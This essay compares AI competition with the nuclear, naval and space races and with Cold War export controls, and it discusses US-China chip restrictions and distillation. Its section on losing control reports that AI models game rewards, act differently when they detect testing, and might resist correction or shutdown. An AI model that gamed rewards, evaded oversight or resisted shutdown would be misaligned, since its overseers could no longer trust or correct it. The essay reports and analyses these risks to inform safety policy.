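AI, unlike nuclear weapons, comes mainly from companies. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) expect companies competing for customers to give too little weight to national interests.

Companies lead AI development and are racing one another, so a government cannot end a race just by changing its own plans. Much of what a rival would want to steal or sabotage is also outside secure government sites. Rehman worries that in a crisis a company might refuse to share an important technology with its own government, or attack a foreign competitor's computers without permission.

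Private companies did a good deal of the nuclear work too. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and Boeing built the Minuteman missile. But they worked to government orders and could not have sold the products to anyone else. Governments can also take control of private industry when they think survival is at stake, so AI companies are independent only as long as governments allow it. Rehman cites Abraham Lincoln's takeover of the telegraph network in the Civil War and the Defense Production Act of 1950, which an American president could use to compel AI companies to support the armed forces.

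### Counting

American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, and analysts could count them. Kissinger and Allison describe nuclear weapons as tangible and AI as "conceptual". They say AI progress happens in laboratories and in people's heads, and outsiders can hardly observe how anyone uses it. In September 1949, filters on American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, but Rehman expects no equivalent signal for the first superintelligent model. Rivals might not learn of it for some time, and its own makers might disagree about whether they had built it.

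Counting nuclear weapons was difficult too, as the bomber and missile gaps showed, and satellites only partly solved the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors needed a radiation detector to tell them apart.

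*The Tragedy of Productivity* describes large-scale compute as partly observable, and an AI data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But chips are only an input. DeepSeek's R1 showed that better methods can get much more out of the same hardware, so two countries with equal numbers of chips could have very unequal models. Counting chips is therefore a less direct way to measure the threat from a rival than counting missiles was during the Cold War.

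### Copying and theft

Moving reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists across a border is slow and conspicuous. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Many companies publish their weights, and Klyman and Piliero note that models one generation behind the best are often free to download. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous material.

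Secrets leaked in the nuclear age too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed bomb designs to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this spying that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

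Fuchs could give the Soviet Union information but not plutonium. Soviet engineers still had to build a reactor to produce it and a plant to extract it, which took years. Someone who steals an AI model has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Large-scale use takes many chips, which is why the United States tries to control them, but a small group can do some harm with a few. Theft, like distillation, also makes a lead less valuable, because a company that spends billions of dollars to get ahead may be paying for its rival's progress.

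### The pace of change

Kissinger and Allison conclude that AI is advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. The talks that led to the first limits on American and Soviet missiles took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. AI companies took less time than that to go from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, to reasoning models such as R1. AI that speeds up AI research could make advances come even faster.

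Nuclear technology also moved quickly at first. In 1952, seven years after Hiroshima, the United States tested a hydrogen device about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped there. Five years later, the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach another continent in half an hour. Military planners in the 1950s would have recognized the complaint that technology was advancing faster than diplomacy. The pace later slowed, partly because bigger explosions stopped being useful, but AI developers have not reached a similar point.

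### Second place

By 1962 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Yet according to Kissinger and Allison, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. The weaker side could therefore deter the stronger one. China relied on the same logic and for decades kept no more than a few hundred warheads. Once a country can destroy its enemy's main cities even after being attacked, a thousand more warheads add little to its safety.

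Klyman and Piliero list "advantages that don't plateau" among the features that AI has and nuclear weapons lack. In cyber conflict, for example, a country is exposed if its rival's models can find software flaws faster than its own models can repair them, however good its models would have seemed a year earlier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds this into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain from mutual restraint. A country that pauses alone to improve safety loses ground, so both cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that security comes from being ahead.

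That assumption fits some uses of AI much better than others. A model that helps discover a drug is just as useful to patients if a foreign model is better. A country in second place, such as China, can also continue to deter an attack with its nuclear weapons unless the leader's AI can somehow disable them.

The superpowers often behaved as though more nuclear weapons would always bring more advantage. At their peak they had more than 60,000 between them, because each feared what the other might do with superiority, even when the extra weapons could do little to change the outcome of a war. Concern about relative position also drives competition over AI, where it is better founded in cyber conflict and perhaps in fast-moving battles, but not across the economy as a whole.

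### Losing control of the technology

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A country that starts a race might be overtaken or might provoke a war, which were also dangers in earlier arms races. The third danger, which they call new, is that people could lose control of the AI, whichever country built it.

Their argument begins with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour that roughly matches what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Training also shows what a model does but not why, so a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. A system with the wrong goal that was far more intelligent than people might resist correction even without any hostility towards them, because gaining power and resources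 and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal.

They think a race makes this more likely because it leaves less time and money for safety research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder and discourages American and Chinese researchers from working together. Rehman, who is more sceptical that AI will transform the nuclear balance, agrees that the alignment problem has no nuclear equivalent, since even the doomsday machine imagined during the Cold War was a simple device with no aims of its own.

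The Manhattan Project offers a partial precedent. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues understood the relevant physics well enough to calculate that it could not, and the project went ahead. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether a superintelligent system would be safe.

They also disagree about the size of the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote that year that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can say much about a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Since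 then, the evidence that models break rules has become more concrete. Rendall and colleagues point to models that knowingly violate restrictions to earn rewards, and to others that can tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. These findings show that current methods of control are unreliable, but not that a more capable model would try to take over.

### A model of racing and safety

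AI builders might not be careful even if an uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

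A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility ("enmity" in the paper). If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting safety to win therefore pays when

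s − d > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > d/e.

The leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of hostility (d/e), up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to gamble. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 1, safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If hostility falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

| Leader's advantage (d) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 0.25 |
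|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

People on both sides of the policy debate can find support here. A larger lead lowers the risk, which is close to Aschenbrenner's case for the United States to compete fiercely. He argued that a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage to get safety right. Less hostility also lowers the risk, which supports those who want the two governments to cooperate. The risk depends only on the ratio of hostility to the lead, so halving hostility lowers it as much as doubling the lead.

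However, the same policy can change both the lead and the level of hostility. Suppose a government increases its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 by holding back its rival, but this raises hostility from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Whether restrictions on a rival make AI safer depends on how strongly the rival reacts, which the model cannot estimate.

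The model also assumes that the leader will use its whole advantage for safety, because the model includes no other use for it. A real government might use the advantage to get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues make this objection to Aschenbrenner, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

### What the model leaves out

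In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. This assumption affects one of the model's most surprising results, that teams are safer when they know less about one another. With two teams, maximum hostility and capabilities that range from 0 to 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 67 per cent, because teams that discover they are close cut their precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that information can raise or lower the risk, since states may also discover that they are far apart and compete less.

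Rivals that can watch and respond to each other may do better with more information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing for ever is no longer a stable outcome and each slows down out of self-interest. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built, because a company that cheats can gain a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

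Fudenberg and Koh wrote their paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down in developing frontier models. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea, while critics warned that government intervention could protect established companies from competition. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the danger could restrain a government only if that government believed in it.

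Another limit is that Armstrong and colleagues let hostility rise to the point where defeat is as bad as disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption in its own model but calls it unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. During the Cold War, though, some people claimed to prefer disaster to defeat, using slogans such as "Better dead than Red."

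Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow disaster to be much worse than defeat. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the more capable side usually wins. Their formulas then give these results:

- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race.
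- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and will race if it doesn't.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Their model also complicates the case for a large lead, because a leader with a comfortable advantage may prefer to pause while a follower that sees a small chance of winning keeps racing. Two of the model's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, and another, Leonard Dung, is one of Rendall's co-authors. The 15 per cent figure is an estimate based on surveys of researchers, and a lower figure would make racing more attractive.

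*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that leaders who believe coming second would be infinitely bad will remove safeguards to go faster, even if the potential disaster is enormous. Together, the models suggest that beliefs about second place matter as much as beliefs about the danger of AI. An official who exaggerates what the loser of a race would suffer could therefore give leaders more reason to remove safeguards.

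In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors also usually increases the danger. With five fully informed teams instead of two, the average risk in the earlier example rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Each country has several companies, so a model with one American team and one Chinese team may understate the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

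None of these models can predict an actual percentage, since nobody can measure d or e. In them, safety work only slows a developer down, though in practice some of it also makes products better. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow instructions safely, and it helped turn ChatGPT into a product that people wanted to use. Where customers reward reliability, a company can be careful without falling behind. Safety and speed conflict most over precautions that customers never notice, such as delaying a model's release to look for hidden goals.

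### Battleships, the Moon and AI

In some ways, AI competition looks more like the race to build battleships before the First World War than the nuclear arms race. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than earlier ones that it made existing fleets obsolete, including Britain's own. This gave Germany the fresh start that Huntington associated with races in quality, and AI companies get one when a new method appears. As with AI, private firms did much of the work, with companies such as Vickers in Britain and Krupp in Germany building many of the ships and guns. Battleships were far easier to see than algorithms, but in 1909 the British government still greatly overestimated how many Germany would soon have and ordered eight of its own in a single year.

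The second-strongest navy was worth much less than the second-strongest nuclear arsenal. Admiral Tirpitz hoped that a German fleet smaller than Britain's would still deter Britain by threatening to do it serious damage. The fleet did not keep Britain out of the war in 1914, and after the Battle of Jutland in 1916 its battleships spent most of their time in port. The value of AI also depends on a country's position relative to its rivals. This makes AI different from nuclear weapons, but the naval arms race had the same feature.

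The race to the Moon had a clear finish, which AI competition lacks. Losing damaged the Soviet Union's prestige but not its security, and its government denied for years that it had been racing. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, whose work Hatz reviews, uses the space race to show that prestige can drive technological competition, and suggests that it may also drive competition between the United States and China. If so, some of the urgency about AI comes from wanting to be seen as the leader.

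| | Battleships | Nuclear weapons | Race to the Moon | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | Little | Some, mainly electricity | Some, from related technology | Very large |
| Who led | Governments, with private shipyards | Governments | Governments | Companies |
| What rivals could see | Ships under construction | Tests and, later, missiles | Launches | Released models and data centres |
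| Value of second place | Low in battle | High if the weapons could survive an attack | Low in prestige, with no loss of security | High in the economy, uncertain in war |

People traded safety for speed in these earlier contests too. At Jutland, British crews kept explosive charges outside their protected stores to fire faster, which probably contributed to the loss of three battlecruisers and more than 3,000 men. In 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1, and the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. Both programmes had been under pressure to meet ambitious schedules.

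AI is harder to count and easier to steal than nuclear weapons, changes faster and involves companies more. These are differences of degree, and governments could narrow several of them by taking more control. AI's range of civilian uses is closer to a difference of kind, because none of the earlier contests was over a technology that most of the economy might come to depend on. The clearest difference of kind is the risk of losing control of AI. Sailors and astronauts died because their own side was hurrying, and a nuclear catastrophe would have required someone to launch weapons, if only by mistake. An uncontrolled superintelligence could harm every country without any government attacking another, so even a state that cares only about its own survival has a reason to want its rival's AI to be safe.

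## How does China differ from the Soviet Union as a rival?

The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons, but its economy was much smaller and largely separate from the American one. China has far fewer warheads than the Soviet Union had. Its economy, however, is comparable in size to the American one and closely tied to it.

| | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Economy relative to the US, market prices | No reliable figure, since the rouble was not freely exchangeable | About 64% (2024), down from about three-quarters (2021) |
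| Economy relative to the US, purchasing power | About 44% (1975) | About 130% (2024) |
| Goods trade with the US | About $4.5 billion, or 1% of US goods trade (1979) | About $580 billion, or 11% of US goods trade (2024) |
| Manufacturing | About 15% of all world manufacturing, against 32% for the US (1980) | About 25% of world output in ten advanced industries, against 22% for the US (2020) |
| Electricity output relative to the US | About 60% (1985) | About 230% (2024) |
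| Treaty allies | Six in the Warsaw Pact (1985), with others such as Vietnam and Mongolia outside it | North Korea |
| Position in the period's leading technology | Three to ten years behind in computers (1970s) | About seven months behind in AI models (average since 2023) |

The economic historian Angus Maddison reconstructed the Soviet purchasing-power figure. The CIA's estimates at the time were higher, at more than half the American level. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated the Soviet share of manufacturing. The figure for China's advanced industries comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund.

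### What the differences mean for strategy

George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed containment in 1947, expected the Soviet system to mellow or break up if the United States held it back for long enough. Economic weakness helped prove him right. The Soviet government spent perhaps 15 per cent of national output on its armed forces. China spends less than 2 per cent, so it could double its military budget and still spend a far smaller share than the Soviet Union did. Measuring China's economy at market prices shows what it can afford to buy abroad, such as oil or Nvidia chips. Measuring it by purchasing power is a better guide to what it can build at home, from power lines to warships.

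American trade with the Soviet Union was small and consisted mostly of farm products. When Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales in 1980 over the invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow bought grain from Argentina and other suppliers, and American farmers complained. Trade with China gives both governments more power to hurt each other. In April 2025 they raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent, then cut most of the increase in May because neither could easily bear them. Trade between the two countries fell steeply that year but remained far above American-Soviet trade at any point in the Cold War.

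China's factories would matter in a long war, in which each side would have to replace lost ships and missiles. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times that of the United States. Chhabra also said China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. American power companies keep about 15 per cent of capacity in reserve and China keeps 80 to 100 per cent, so electricity is unlikely to limit Chinese data centres soon.

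Allies are the clearest American advantage. The United States has defence treaties with the other 31 members of NATO and with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, among others. China's partnership with Russia is close but includes no promise to fight for each other. Several American partners also control steps in chipmaking that China cannot yet perform, so Washington needs their consent to deny China the technology. On the other hand, the Soviet Union spent heavily on propping up its allies, while China has few such expenses.

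### A second Cold War?

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in 2019 that a second cold war had already begun, as a dispute over tariffs between the United States and China grew into one over technology and political ideas. He had earlier helped coin the word "Chimerica" for the near-fusion of the two countries' economies, and he treats their separation as part of the new conflict. In *The New Cold War* (2021), the historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis think the two countries are in a cold war if the term means any long rivalry between great powers that stops short of open fighting. They don't expect a repeat of the Cold War with the Soviet Union, which was a particular conflict with its own causes.

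Brands gives ideology a large role. In a 2018 article in the journal *Survival*, he argued that authoritarian governments feel threatened by the mere existence of powerful democracies. Chinese documents offer some support. In 2013 the Communist Party circulated an internal warning, known as Document No. 9, against constitutional democracy, "universal values" and an independent press.

Odd Arne Westad, a Yale historian of the Cold War, sees similarities between China and the Soviet Union, including a communist party that regards American power as a threat to its rule. But in *The Sources of Chinese Conduct* (2019), he describes China's leaders as driven more by nationalism than by a wish to spread communism, and notes that China is part of a world economy that the Soviet Union mostly stayed out of. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist and former State Department official, argues in *There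 Will Not Be a New Cold War* (2021) that the Cold War combined a worldwide struggle over ideology, separate economic blocs and opposing alliance systems, none of which exists between the United States and China.

Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "cold war". Hardly anyone on either side denies that the two economies are more entangled than the Soviet and American ones were, or that Beijing no longer backs communist revolutions abroad as it did under Mao. They disagree more substantively about whether economic ties restrain governments. Westad himself is not reassured by these ties. By 2024 he was comparing the United States and China to Britain and Germany before 1914, which traded heavily with each other and still went to war.

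### How far apart are the two countries in AI?

On broad measures, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to lead that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. DeepSeek's own technical paper estimated a smaller gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

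The gap between US and Chinese AI models looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a "record-low" 6 per cent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and in October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 per cent, also described as a record low (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The October figure is higher than the one from April, which shows that the numbers come from different tests and do not form a single series.

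A small gap in test scores can also hide a large difference in ability. If one model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly and another 94 per cent, the scores are only three points apart, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. The error rate matters more than the score to someone who leaves a model to work alone for hours. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem, although a month represents more progress when the technology is moving faster.

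After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some commentators concluded that the United States had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages, in rankings by Arena, which asks people to choose between answers from two unnamed models. Other results were less impressive. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a detailed review, described K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index as "exactly on the Chinese trend line". A joint evaluation by the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

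There is better evidence that the gap narrowed somewhat in the first half of 2026. The British institute found that on cyber tasks, recent Chinese open models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. Developments since September suggest the gap may be growing again. OpenAI has released its much stronger GPT-6 Astra, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has missed its planned November date for its next flagship model. A gap of roughly four to eight months is a fair estimate for late 2026.

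The gap in chips is far larger. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia, and each Huawei chip is much weaker. In equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce a little under 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

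The same 4 per cent figure appeared earlier in McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations by a former Biden White House technology policy official. It was McGuire's high case, which assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, though it is often quoted as a simple forecast. With one million chips, already at the upper end of public projections, the share fell below 3 per cent. Neither company accounts for all of its country's AI chips, since other Chinese firms made about half of the domestic AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and Google and Amazon design their own chips in the United States.

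American companies also invest far more in AI than Chinese ones. American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese counterparts when McGuire wrote, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. The AI Index put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion, more than two and a half times the previous year's figure. Chinese developers earn less from customers. Z.AI had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's 2026 assessment of its GLM-5.2 model, although investors valued the company at $65 billion by the following July.

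China trails the United States in AI by months rather than years, despite having much less compute. This is partly because Chinese companies have good researchers and use their chips efficiently, and partly because they have rented American chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and learned from the outputs of American models. The Soviet Union used several of the same methods to obtain Western computers.

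### How CoCom worked

The United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It grew to 17 members, including Japan, and lasted until 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Delegates met in Paris, mostly in secret, and agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country asked the others for an exception, and any of them could block it. Each government then issued licences and policed its own companies.

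CoCom began controlling computer exports in 1958. Its members allowed some sales but argued over how fast the machines could be. American companies had the fastest computers, so strict limits hurt them less than they hurt the Europeans, who wanted markets in the East. *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Washington kept Britain committed to CoCom by letting it sell slower machines while strictly controlling faster ones. Washington sometimes stopped its own companies too, as when the Carter administration blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to Moscow in 1977.

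In the 1950s, China faced an even stricter embargo than the Soviet Union because it fought in the Korean War. According to Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Chinese discussions of today's chip controls tend to refer to that embargo more than to the Soviet case. But in 1983 Washington gave China more access to advanced technology while keeping strict limits on the Soviet Union, because it saw China as a counterweight to Moscow.

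The Soviet Union often got around CoCom's export controls. Soviet intelligence employed several thousand officers to collect Western technology, and buyers obtained computers and chipmaking equipment through front companies and neutral countries. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied computer-controlled milling machines that helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. Norwegian officials had licensed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. The United States punished both companies, but Galeev and Sastry consider this the only evasion that provoked a strong American response.

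### Copying IBM

In December 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a family of computers that could run programs written for IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. It wanted compatibility with IBM because customers around the world had already written thousands of programs for IBM machines, more than Soviet institutes could hope to write themselves. Engineers studied IBM's published manuals and machines obtained through third countries, then redesigned the circuits to suit the parts that Soviet and East European factories could make. The first computers in the series, often called Ryad, appeared in about 1972, when IBM had already moved on to the System/370.

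Copying IBM also drew money and people away from original Soviet designs. Soviet engineers had designed some good computers of their own, above all the BESM-6 of 1967, whose chief designer, Sergei Lebedev, opposed the copying. A country that copies its rival's computers also has to start again each time the rival releases a new model.

Historians disagree about how much CoCom contributed to the Soviet lag. In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study for the Hoover History Lab, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) attribute the lag mainly to Soviet institutions. They note that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, yet the gap did not close during that decade. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because CoCom restricted the fastest computers throughout. Soviet planners also wasted much of what they obtained. Galeev and Sastry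 describe a truck factory, military plants, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another.

In *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) gives Western controls more weight, arguing that they shaped Soviet technology policy and that choices on both sides widened the gap far more than anyone had anticipated. Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom broadly worked despite the smuggling. These views are compatible if controls made foreign computers scarce and expensive, and a badly organised economy made poor use of the few it got. In that case, the same controls should do less damage to a country that is better at absorbing technology.

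Levin and colleagues think China is better at this, but they found similar organisational problems there and suggested these might protect the American lead more than any export control. They wrote in April 2023, before DeepSeek and its competitors came within months of the leading American models.

### The controls on chips

The Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 covered chipmaking machines and AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. American law also applies to foreign companies that use American technology. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

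These controls cover fewer goods than CoCom's early lists, which included typewriters, and they exploit narrower chokepoints. Only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, has had to use older machines. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC's circuits about half as dense as those from the best factories in Taiwan until at least 2030.

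The Trump administration loosened the controls in December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. McGuire calculated that this chip had more than six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there, and that three million of them would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales have not reached that scale. Chinese companies had to wait months to order the chips, and could then order them only for specific institutions and purposes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Beijing wanted its AI companies to have good chips, but it also wanted them to buy from Huawei.

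Smugglers have supplied China with some of the chips it could not buy. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In an older case, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, that ended up with Huawei despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 output relies on smuggled memory or foreign memory the company stockpiled before the ban, and expects the stockpile to run out this year.

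Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally take the simpler route of renting time on one in Malaysia or another country. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences intended to restrict such rentals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) lists special provisions for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying companies based in the United States. American policy now lets China buy some Nvidia H200 chips while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

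The early effects of US restrictions look significant. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year but may now have to wait until 2027. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, some of whom may want to convince Washington that the controls work or persuade Beijing to provide more help.

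### Distillation

Distillation requires training a weaker model on a very large number of answers from a stronger one. Worked solutions are especially valuable because they show the weaker model how to approach a problem, which saves much of the trial and error that went into developing the stronger model. Many companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The technique itself is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing products.

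On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. The practice seems to have continued. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot have relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released days before the agencies' warning.

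It is uncertain how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. Reuters quoted one unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit Chinese companies' efficiency. The delay to Z.AI's model is some of the better evidence that distillation matters, since a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to stronger safeguards against distillation. But in the same month Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design lets it perform as well as models about three times its size.

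Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, resembles the Soviet copying of IBM computers in that the copier depends on its rival's next product and will struggle to take the lead by copying alone. But distillation is much faster. The Soviet Union needed about eight years to turn an IBM design into its own machines, because every part had to be made in a factory. A Chinese company can train on an American model's answers within weeks of the model's release, and its engineers can combine those answers with original work, as DeepSeek has done.

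### Do the controls make China self-sufficient?

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese companies supplied about 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from customers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero. No Soviet computer company had customers like Huawei's, whose orders fund its research and give Chinese programmers a reason to write software for its chips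 instead of Nvidia's.

A related argument is that chip scarcity makes Chinese engineers inventive, and that efficient methods such as DeepSeek's will still be useful if chips become plentiful.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper calling for tighter controls, replies that Beijing was already determined to replace foreign chips. China created its main chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" programme the following year, long before the controls on AI chips. Anthropic also argues that better methods cannot make up for a shortage of compute, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Executives of Chinese AI companies have named the chip shortage as a chief constraint. Anthropic and Nvidia have opposing commercial interests in this question.

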